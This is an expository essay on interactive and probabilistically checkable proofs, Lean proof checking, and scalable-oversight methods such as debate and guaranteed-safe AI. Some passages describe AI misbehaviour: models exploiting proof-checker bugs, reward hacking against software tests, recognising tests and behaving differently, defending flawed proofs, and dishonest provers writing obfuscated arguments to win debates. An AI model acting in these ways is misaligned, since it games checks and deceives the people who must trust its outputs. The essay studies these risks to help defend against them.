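These conversations are interactive oracle proofs. The prover and verifier take turns, with the prover sending long messages and the verifier replying with random coins. The verifier reads only a few positions of each message. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum say that efficient proofs of this kind are at the core of the leading practical systems.

Interaction shortens the proof because the prover responds only to the verifier's actual coin tosses, while a classical PCP has to contain responses to every possible sequence of tosses.

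A central component of many such systems is FRI, a test that a table is close to a polynomial of low degree in one variable. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*, introduced it. The test repeatedly folds the table into a smaller one. Here is an example with arithmetic modulo 17. The polynomial is

**f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + x³ = (3 + 2x²) + x(5 + x²)**

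and the prover's table lists its values at the eight points 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. The verifier sends a random number, say 4. The prover writes y for x² and combines the two brackets:

**(3 + 2y) + 4(5 + y) = 6 + 6y**

The eight points have only four distinct squares, 1, 4, 13 and 16, so the new table has four entries. The degree has fallen from 3 to 1. If the verifier's next number is 2, the prover folds again and gets 6 + 2 · 6 = 1, a constant.

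To check the first fold, the verifier picks a random point, say x = 2, and reads f(2) = 12 and f(−2) = 10. The first bracket is half their sum, which is 11, and the second is their difference divided by 2x, which is 9. The folded table should therefore contain 11 + 4 · 9 = 13 at y = 4, which it does.

A cheating prover may start with a table that is far from every polynomial of low degree. For almost every random number the verifier sends, the correctly folded table is also far from low degree, so correct folding does not end in a constant. If the prover falsifies a fold, the new table must contradict the previous one at many points, and the verifier may check one of them. Over a field with 2⁶⁴ elements, a classical PCP would need 2⁶⁴ versions of the first folded table alone, one for every number the verifier might send.

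Ben-Sasson and colleagues fold four entries into one each time, so a table with 2³⁰ entries (about a billion) takes 15 rounds. They compare FRI with the older proof of proximity by Ben-Sasson and Sudan. For a table of this size and a code of rate 1/8, their formulas give:

| | Older proof of proximity | FRI |
|---|---|---|
| prover's operations | at least 176 billion | below 6.4 billion |
| entries added to the proof | at least 176 billion | below 358 million |
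| queries | about 370 million, divided by the distance to detect | 60 |
| verifier's operations | at least as many as the queries | at most 630 |

The comparison covers distances up to about 0.156, where the older formula requires more queries than the table has entries. A spot check that makes that many queries is useless, even though its length and query count look excellent in asymptotic notation.

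The older systems' rejection probability also fell by a constant factor in each round. If that factor were one half, 15 rounds would leave 1/32,768 of the original probability. FRI loses a negligible amount per round as long as the distance is small enough, so it can use many rounds.

In a deployed system, the prover keeps its tables and sends a hash commitment to each one, which fixes its contents. The prover then reveals only the entries the verifier asks for. A further hash can supply the verifier's random coins, so the prover can produce the whole proof without interaction. Boneh, in *FRI and Proximity Proofs*, calls a test such as FRI the key ingredient of this construction. The guarantee is weaker than that of a PCP because a prover with unlimited computing power could break the hash function.

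### Verifying without reading the computation

A verifier that makes few queries can still be slow, because it must also read the claim. But claims about long computations are often short. The claim "program P, on input x, outputs y after T steps" may take up a few kilobytes even if T is a billion. For a broad class of such computations, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2019) constructed interactive oracle proofs with proof length O(T), a constant number of queries, and verification time polynomial in log T.

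A verifier that runs in polylogarithmic time cannot read all of a long input x, such as a large database. *Short PCPs Verifiable in Polylogarithmic Time* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2006) therefore uses PCPs of proximity, which establish only that the claim holds for some input close to x.

### What proving costs in practice

FRI's limit of six operations per table entry does not include producing the table. The prover has to run the computation, translate every step into polynomial constraints, and evaluate the polynomials, usually with a fast Fourier transform. For 2³⁰ entries, the transform alone takes on the order of 30 billion operations.

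The translation can account for much of the proof's length and computing time. Ben-Sasson and colleagues estimated that one application of the common hash function SHA-2 needs a table of about 2¹⁹ entries, while a hash function based on the AES cipher needs 2¹². So two programs that take similar time on an ordinary computer can differ a hundredfold in the work needed to prove that they ran correctly.

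For a neural network, the claim to prove is that a network with certain fixed weights produced a certain output from a certain input. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which the sum check handles well. The other operations, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers, fit finite-field arithmetic badly and need lookup tables or approximations.

In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, producing a proof of under 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, in under 25 seconds. An ordinary run takes roughly a second for the larger model and less than a second for GPT-2, so proving took perhaps hundreds of times as long. Both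 systems use the sum check rather than FRI.

Such a proof would stop a company from charging for a large model and secretly running a small one. It would not show whether the model's answer is true.

### Proven and conjectured errors

The number of queries a deployed system needs depends on how strong a soundness bound has been proved. For a code of rate 1/8, the 2017 theorem guarantees that one run of FRI has a probability of about 0.156 of rejecting a table very far from the code. Ben-Sasson and colleagues conjectured that the rejection probability is essentially the table's distance from the code, which can be as high as about 7/8. Reducing the error to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes 327 runs under the proven bound and 27 under the conjectured one.

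A twelvefold saving is attractive, and many systems chose their parameters by relying on conjectures like this one. Ben-Sasson and colleagues later modified theirs. In November 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved several related conjectures that FRI-based systems and two successors, STIR and WHIR, had relied on. These conjectures assumed good behaviour at every distance up to 1 minus the rate. Crites and Stewart proposed replacements that stop slightly short of that limit.

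The counterexamples do not affect the proven bounds or produce a forged proof. But a system that relied on one of the false conjectures now needs another justification for its claimed error, which requires either assuming a weaker conjecture or making more queries.

### When spot-checking pays

Suppose that proving a computation's result takes 1,000 times as much computing time as running the computation. If only one person needs to check the result, and their computer is as good as the prover's, they should just rerun the computation. If 10,000 people need to check it, producing one proof takes a tenth as much computing time as 10,000 reruns, provided that verification is fast. A proof can also help someone with only a phone, who may be unable to rerun the computation at all, even if producing the proof takes more computing time in total.

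If a laptop can check a formal proof written in Lean in an hour, there is little point in spending weeks of computing time on an encoding that lets the laptop finish in a second. Spot-checking is useful when the checker lacks the computing time to read the whole proof and someone else has enough to encode it.

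## Deciding which AI outputs can be given in a checkable form

An AI system can offer a proof only for a claim precise enough to have one, and much of what such systems write is not that precise. Four questions determine what kind of check is possible for a particular output:

- Is there an exact specification, meaning a statement so precise that a program can tell what counts as a proof of it?
- Who wrote the specification, and has anyone apart from the model read it?
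- Can the model supply a proof that its output meets the specification?
- Can the checker read that proof whole?

An output can be proved correct only against an exact specification. If the model wrote the specification and nobody has read it, a valid proof may establish something useless. If the model cannot supply a proof, its output may still be right, but the user has to judge it by other means. A PCP, or a related practical proof system, helps mainly when a proof exists but is too long for the checker to read.

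| Output | Exact specification | What a check guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematical theorem | yes, once somebody has written the statement formally | the formal statement follows from the axioms | whether it is the statement mathematicians meant |
| program with a specification | yes, for the properties somebody wrote down | the program has those properties on every input | all other properties, the compiler and the hardware |
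| claim that a given computation was run | yes: the program, its input and its output | this program gives this output on this input | whether the output is true or useful |
| contract or policy report | only for parts, such as sums and dates | those parts are correct | whether the terms or the advice are any good |

### How Lean checks every step

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "whole number". A proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" is a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even.

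The kernel is the small program inside Lean that checks proofs. If someone applies this theorem to 6, the kernel confirms that the other argument is a proof that 6 is even. It would reject a proof that 8 is even, because that proof has the wrong type. The kernel also accepts the result as a proof that 36 is even, because it can compute 6².

*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how Lean's kernel checks a whole file. For each theorem, the kernel works out the type of the supplied proof and compares it with the statement. Every theorem must rest on earlier ones or on axioms, so one false step among millions makes the check fail. Nobody has to trust the person, program or AI system that found the proof, because only the finished proof goes to the kernel.

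Proof checkers are usually fast enough to make a PCP unnecessary. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, times them on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In late November 2026, the official kernel needed 33.7 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest independent checker needed 63 seconds.

Those 63 seconds amount to about 380 billion machine instructions. With Gay and Jeronimo's construction, a PCP for that computation would be about 70 terabytes, even ignoring constant factors, and would save the checker about a minute. A short cryptographic proof could still help someone who is not allowed to see the Lean proof.

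### When the checker itself is wrong

A proof assistant's kernel uses no randomness, so it has no soundness error in the PCP sense. The risk is a bug in the kernel, and rerunning the kernel does not reduce that risk. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find an invalid proof that passes because of a bug.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a file containing the statement without a proof, and the untrusted party submits a second file with the proof. Comparator checks that the statement and every definition it depends on are the same in both files. It also rejects any axioms beyond the permitted ones, and it can check the proof with several independently written kernels.

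Even this procedure has failed. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that the official kernel accepted the file because it failed to check parts of a definition that the rest of the definition never used. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug.

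The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that a malicious program could use the kernel bug to prove any statement, even under comparator. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a short example. A second checker helps only if it does not copy the first one's mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a separate checker that can verify all of Mathlib, but it had the same bug because the affected code was ported from the official kernel.

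A false proof can also mislead a user without exploiting a kernel bug. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), it exploited a fault in a function that cuts up text, and Lean's developers have since patched the fault.

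### Whether the statement is the intended one

Even a perfect kernel would not solve the specification problem, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a theorem begins "let x be a real number with x² < 0". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof that x is the solution to an open problem. A real case would be less obvious, such as a long definition that no object can satisfy because of a small mistake.

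Formal languages also have conventions that differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and 1/0 equals 0. A statement that looks like a familiar theorem can therefore be false, or true for a trivial reason.

It therefore matters who writes the statement. Comparator compares a proof with a statement from a trusted source, but someone must still have written that statement correctly. If a model supplies both the statement and the proof, a mathematician does not need to read the proof but must read the statement and all the definitions behind it.

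### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which included the Unique Games proof, raised this problem on a large scale. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in the release (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. About 156 of the problems (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal in frontier mathematics.

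At that time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The difficulty varies by result. One paper proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so a complete formal proof would have to include those too.

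A reader must work through the argument to check any result that has no Lean proof, which usually takes far longer than producing the result did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average production time of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and OpenAI promises to add more Lean proofs as they become available.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, offered a Lean proof for every result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, published on 11 November, put the share of October's results with a Lean proof at about a third. Its lower figure may come from counting on the day of release or from treating partial formalisations differently.

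A formal proof can also establish a narrower claim than the one announced. When OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean formalisation, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published claim was narrower than the announced one.

### Translating existing mathematics

The supply of formal proofs is growing quickly because AI systems have become much better at translating ordinary proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine describes how fast this changed in 2026:

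- In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors.
- In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines of code.
- On 9 November, Anthropic researchers announced that the same task now took 30 hours.
- In early November, the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood.
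- By 10 November, there was a formal proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had first claimed this result in 2013, and his argument grew to more than 500 pages.

Axiom Math reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers on the classification, all of them minor and correctable. The theorem was true, but its written proof contained mistakes that human readers had not removed in decades.

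Even with better translation, someone still has to read the statements, and some theorems are much harder to state than others. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but the classification of finite simple groups names 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and a mistake in any of their definitions would change what the theorem means.

### Programs, computations and contracts

Writing a complete specification for a program is harder than it looks. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input excludes that program, but still allows one that takes a year to sort a hundred names.

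lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, comes with a proof that it works correctly on every input. But a tester found two bugs, both outside the part that the proof covers. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives a longer list of what users of a compiled program must trust, including Lean's compiler, a second compiler that produces the machine code, any hand-written replacements for Lean functions, and the hardware.

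A claim that a given computation was run already has an exact specification. For a language model, the specification includes the weights, so the company running the model must first commit to a fixed set of them. Checking the claim directly would mean repeating the run, and a customer may be unable to do that because the model is too large or its weights are secret. Interactive proof systems related to PCPs are useful here, even though producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

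In a contract, a program can check that the instalments add up to the total price, that every defined term has a definition, and that no deadline falls before the starting date. But it can't check whether someone has made "reasonable efforts", because the phrase has no definition that a program could apply. The author could replace such phrases with formal ones, but somebody would then have to judge whether the replacements keep the meaning, since that can't be formally proved. Similarly, the arithmetic in a policy report can be correct even if its prediction that a tax cut will raise employment is wrong.

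### Models trained to prove their own answers

A user who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training the model to prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier is an ordinary program with a proven soundness error s, so it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model does.

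They define a model's verifiability for questions x from some distribution:

**verifiability = Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer to x]**

If a model has verifiability β and the verifier has soundness error s, the model answers at least a fraction β − s of the questions correctly. Verifiability is an average over questions, so it may fall if the questions change, but the bound on soundness error holds for every question and every prover.

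In their experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Arithmetic offers a short proof for this task. For 1071 and 462, the answer is 21, and a prover can add that

**7 · 462 − 3 · 1071 = 21**

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A model that claimed the answer was 7 could not write a similar equation, because every such combination is a multiple of 21. This check needs no randomness and has soundness error 0.

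PaperNotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* tests two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model tries to convince the verifier, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This method needs no records, but the model learns nothing from the verifier until some attempts succeed. The paper reports 96% verifiability with annotated transcript learning, where the records also show intermediate steps. When the model fails to convince the verifier, the user knows not to rely on that answer.

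The task is tiny compared with what language models do, but Amit and colleagues point out that a widely used way of training those models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is a version of the second training method. In practice the verifier is often an answer key or a set of software tests. Tests have no proven bound on their soundness error, so a model can be rewarded for an incorrect program that passes them.

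For tasks that nobody can specify exactly, the verifier could learn from examples. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider programming tasks that depend on a description in ordinary language and on unstated knowledge of the world. They train a weaker, trusted network to question a stronger one and decide whether its code matches the description. This extends the idea to many more tasks, but the verifier learns from a limited set of labelled examples, so its resistance to a new, cleverer prover has to be tested by experiment.

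### Proposals to require proofs from powerful AI

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should come with proofs that they meet safety requirements. People may be unable to understand such a system or find the proof themselves, but a simple program can check a proof no matter where it came from.

Both later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the model. The verifier may produce a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

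Their case rests on the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Testing also relies on later situations resembling the tested ones, so it cannot rule out that a system recognises tests and behaves differently outside them. They cite bridges as a precedent. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

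The main objection is that the physical and social world has no adequate specification. A delivery robot that takes two seconds to stop might come with a proof that it never hits anyone. If the world model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second, the robot only has to allow for someone covering 4 metres while it stops. If a child runs faster than 2 metres per second, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. For a system that gives political or medical advice, the model would have to describe how people respond to advice, and the specification would have to define harm.

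Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. They reply that a definition can be specific to one setting, and developers can combine several specifications or learn a range of them from data. They also want world models to be conservative where possible, allowing for more than is likely to happen. The robot's model could assume people move at up to 10 metres per second, which would cover the running child. But the robot would then have to allow for 20 metres instead of 4, which might keep it off most pavements.

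This reply is convincing for machines with a narrow task in well-understood surroundings. It is weaker for general assistants, because a learned specification is an AI output that nobody has proved correct. If the specification wrongly classes one in a hundred harmful actions as acceptable, a system proved to comply with it may still take one of those actions.

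## Why an argument in ordinary language cannot be spot-checked with a guarantee

A model that drafts a contract or gives advice can usually argue for its conclusion, and the argument may be longer than anyone wants to read. Spot-checking would be very useful here. To see why the PCP construction does not provide it, take a short argument about a late delivery:

1. The contract requires delivery by 1 May.
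2. Clause 14 extends the deadline by the length of any delay that the supplier could not reasonably have prevented.
3. A strike at the port delayed the goods by ten days.
4. The supplier could not reasonably have prevented this delay.
5. So the deadline moved to 11 May.
6. The goods arrived on 9 May, so the supplier delivered on time.

Suppose step 4 is false, because the port workers announced the strike a month ahead and another port was open.

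### Trying to write the argument as constraints

A Cook–Levin table needs a fixed list of legal windows, but no such list settles whether the facts about the strike justify step 4. Two lawyers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what a reasonable supplier would have done.

Mathematical prose has a milder form of this problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) tells a language model that grades proofs not to ask whether a proof has a defect, because every published proof compresses some steps and leaves some hypotheses unstated. The model has to judge how serious a defect is, and no fixed rule does that.

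The windows also have to be small. Step 5 looks like simple arithmetic, but a definition on page 2 of the contract might limit "delay" to delays at the supplier's own factory, or clause 31 might require written notice within 48 hours. A verifier that reads only two neighbouring sentences would miss either condition, and a constraint that covers the whole contract is not small.

Some of the context may not be written down anywhere. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs one step at a time. It failed to verify 3 of 11 valid proofs because its language model lacked certain conventions of the field, by which specialists assume that some objects have properties nobody states.

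We can ignore both problems and give each step a variable that is 1 if the step is true. The constraints are "if steps 1 to 4 are true, so is step 5" and "if step 5 is true, so is step 6". The prover sets all six variables to 1, and both constraints hold, so the value is 1 even though the supplier was late. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls the rest of such an argument "locally valid but globally unsound". A PCP for these constraints would work, but it would only prove that the six sentences can all be true together. Exposing the error would require a constraint that compares step 4 with what happened at the port, and nobody can compute that from the prover's bits.

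Encoding the text itself would not let the verifier check the reasoning, because a false argument has just as valid a codeword as a true one. A polynomial code would turn the argument's roughly 400 characters, or 3,200 bits, into a long table. The verifier could test whether the table is close to a codeword and recover any letter even if part of the table were damaged. Deleting the word "not" from step 4 would change most of the table, but the verifier has only one table and so has nothing to compare it with. In a PCP, the distance between codewords is useful because the verifier can also test constraints that a wrong message breaks, whereas encoding the text provides no such constraints on the reasoning.

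### A human judge as an oracle

A person could instead decide whether each step is valid. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) represent the person as an oracle, a function O that takes a question of l bits and returns 0 or 1. Anyone can ask it questions, but nobody can see how it arrives at the answers. A program can then combine many judgements, for instance by asking about each of the 1,000 clauses of a contract and approving the contract if every answer is yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts and laws as their example because a single character can matter, as when misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

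The translation into constraints still works. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* uses 3SAT clauses with one extra term, which is true if the oracle answers yes to the question spelled out by certain variables. The difficulty comes when the prover and verifier turn these clauses into polynomials. The verifier then needs values at elements of a finite field other than 0 and 1, but the judge answers only questions made of 0s and 1s.

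For very short questions, this is easy to fix. If the judge answers yes to 00 and 11 and no to 01 and 10, the polynomial that matches these answers is again 1 − x − y + 2xy, and modulo 101 its value at the point (10, 3) is 48. But writing it down requires all four answers. In general, the polynomial's value at a point r is

**sum over all questions a of O(a) · w(a, r)**

where the weight w(a, r) is a product with one factor for each bit of a: rᵢ if the bit is 1, and 1 − rᵢ if it is 0. Unless some coordinate of r is 0 or 1, none of the weights is zero, so changing one answer to one question changes the value. For questions of 3,200 bits, the sum has 2³²⁰⁰ terms. The verifier cannot compute it, and it cannot ask the judge either, because no sentence has a first bit equal to 10.

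The sum check ends with this computation, because the verifier must work out the polynomial's value at a random point by itself. If the polynomial includes the judge's answers, the prover can claim any value.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can question the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani had suggested that the results on interactive proofs fail to relativise because computations with an oracle lose their local checkability. Fortnow argued that local checkability does relativise if the checker can point to a question in the proof instead of copying it out. He attributed the failure to the algebra, and showed that IP = PSPACE still holds for oracles that also supply the values, at points other than 0 and 1, of a polynomial that extends the oracle.

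In *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, Jutla, Patthak and Rudra found that the gap-amplification part of the PCP theorem's proof also relativises, though they attribute this to how their verifier accesses the oracle.

### Theorems that become false with an oracle

If only the known proofs failed, somebody might find another one. But with some oracles the theorems themselves are false.

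Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP = PSPACE fails with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers. Their example is the claim that the oracle answers yes to an odd number of n-bit questions. A program with little memory can check whether the claim is true by asking every question in turn and flipping a stored bit after each yes.

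For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 questions. Suppose a verifier asks 1,000 of them and accepts the claim with probability above 2/3 when it is true. If we change the oracle's answer to one question chosen at random, the claim becomes false, but the prover can behave as if nothing had changed. The verifier can detect the change only if it asks that question, and on average the probability of this is below 0.1%. It therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

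Fortnow did the same for the PCP theorem. There is an oracle with which, for every fixed k, some problem in NP has no PCP whose verifier reads only n^k bits, even if the verifier may toss polynomially many coins. The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes to at least one question of a certain length.

Suppose the claim is that an oracle answers yes to at least one 100-bit question. An ordinary proof is such a question, and an ordinary verifier reads it and asks the oracle. Now suppose another verifier reads only ten bits of the proof and then asks up to 1,000 questions. Once it has tossed its coins, those ten bits can have 1,024 patterns, so the prover can lead it to at most about a million of the roughly 10³⁰ possible questions. If the oracle answers yes to only one question, chosen at random, this verifier will almost certainly never ask it, however the proof is encoded, so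 it cannot tell a true claim from a false one.

Later results rule out even small savings. Without an oracle, a PCP verifier can check a computation of t steps in time that grows like a power of log t. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved that with a random oracle, some computations of t steps have no PCP verifier whose running time grows more slowly than t. If the claim comes with an ordinary proof of about t bits, a verifier may also have to read at least a constant fraction of t bits, even if it has much more time.

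Chiesa and Liu had a practical reason to ask. Cryptographers spend much effort designing hash functions that are easy to express as polynomials. This effort would be unnecessary if PCPs worked for hash functions as black boxes.

Practical proof systems often need to be sound only against provers with limited computing power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, showed that this weaker requirement does not help with a random oracle (ROM stands for "random oracle model"), even if the prover and verifier exchange messages. Their cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but reverses the oracle's answer to one chosen question. This takes no more computing power than being honest, and a verifier that asks the oracle few questions will rarely notice.

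*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition that if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Suppose a program approves a contract if the judge accepts all 1,000 clauses, and the judge would reject clause 417, but the prover reports 1,000 acceptances. A PCP can establish that the program approves the contract given those reports, but not that the reports are true. The other 999 answers contain no information about clause 417, so a verifier has to put 500 clauses to the judge to have a 50% chance of finding the bad one.

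### How much this says about real judges

People do not answer at random, and someone who rejects a clause will probably reject a close paraphrase of it. Chiesa and Liu point out that if a verifier could learn an oracle from a few questions, it could replace the oracle with an ordinary subroutine, and the known constructions might then apply. The theorems prove that no method can work for every possible judge, but they leave open whether one could work with an actual human judge. Such a method would have to rely on some regularity in the judge's answers or on some special feature of the task.

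Nobody has described human judgement precisely enough for us to rely on such a regularity. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore proposed a rule of thumb, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues satisfy this rule by having two models argue against each other before the judge. Chen and colleagues instead look for tasks that can tolerate a few wrong answers.

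The Institute's researchers accept that somebody may find a useful application that breaks the rule, and they would welcome one, since methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. The rule also applies only where the judge is something like a human. If the verifier is an ordinary program, like the one that checks greatest common divisors, the prover and verifier can use algebra freely. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice. A shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition, but AI systems also have intuitions they cannot explain, which need a second oracle to represent them.

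### How well people and models find the faulty step

A human spot check can have a guarantee if the requirements form a fixed list. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If there are 200 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/200, whatever arguments the model produces. This soundness bound is valid but weak. The organiser would need 598 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. If the organiser also wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a thousand, a perfect schedule passes all 598 checks only 55% of the time.

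Arguments in prose have no such list. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Most of the recent tests use language models as judges and mathematical proofs as arguments. They use two measures that *FaithSieve* (2026) defines. Binary accuracy is how often a judge correctly classifies a proof as valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the judge to name the first wrong step, so a judge that rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason is counted as correct only under binary accuracy.

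Establishing the right answers itself takes a lot of human work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, needed more than 500 hours to label the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that this benchmark has 200 solutions, so each took more than two and a half hours on average. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 automatic judges and found that, with a few exceptions, open-source models lagged behind closed ones.

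The results on research mathematics are good on average, but the samples are small:

| Test | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs*, a model reading each proof whole | 8 of 10 | not given |
| *SnapJudge*, counting severity scores of 5 or more out of 10 | 12 of 17 | 2 of 13 |

In the first test, the two proofs the model missed presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous-looking form, and the model lacked the knowledge to identify them as false. A cheating prover would look for errors of this kind.

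Two models in *MathCoPilot* (2026) did better, each rejecting both of the flawed proofs it was given. But those flaws were planted, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that planted errors can be ones that would not occur in practice. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested models on incorrect results from real papers. The models at first endorsed the proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments, though they followed the objection well once a person had pointed to the flaw.

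People miss errors too. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OSVerify, a checking system that runs on leading language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after correction. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result. This is weak evidence about what people can find in prose alone, because those ten results have Lean proofs and the assessments differ in depth.

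Each run of a PCP check uses fresh random bits, but reviewers with similar knowledge can all miss the same mistake, however often the review is repeated. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. After GPT-6 Pro repaired an earlier error, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof.

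Human judges also do not behave like a single oracle with fixed answers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers, but they disagreed about which mistakes were substantive.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest prover can make an error much harder to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the prover nor a competing model could find with a realistic amount of computation. The prover only needs an argument for a false conclusion in which no single step looks suspicious, and it doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

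Suppose an argument in ordinary language has 1,000 steps, and a critic considers each one 99.9% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%. The critic has good reason to doubt the conclusion but cannot point to a bad step. In the usual form of debate, a model that cannot find a flaw in its opponent's argument loses, so the opponent can win by obfuscating.

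The Institute's researchers designed a protocol in which the critic assigns a probability to each step instead of having to find the false one. The protocol gives an answer only when small changes in those probabilities would not affect it.

### Training models to write checkable prose

If prose cannot be encoded, perhaps models can learn to write prose that is easier to check. A prover–verifier game trains a large model to write solutions and a smaller one to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, alternating between the two over several rounds. The large model is sometimes trained to write correct solutions that the smaller one will accept, and sometimes wrong ones that it will accept. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied this method to school mathematics problems and found that it also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

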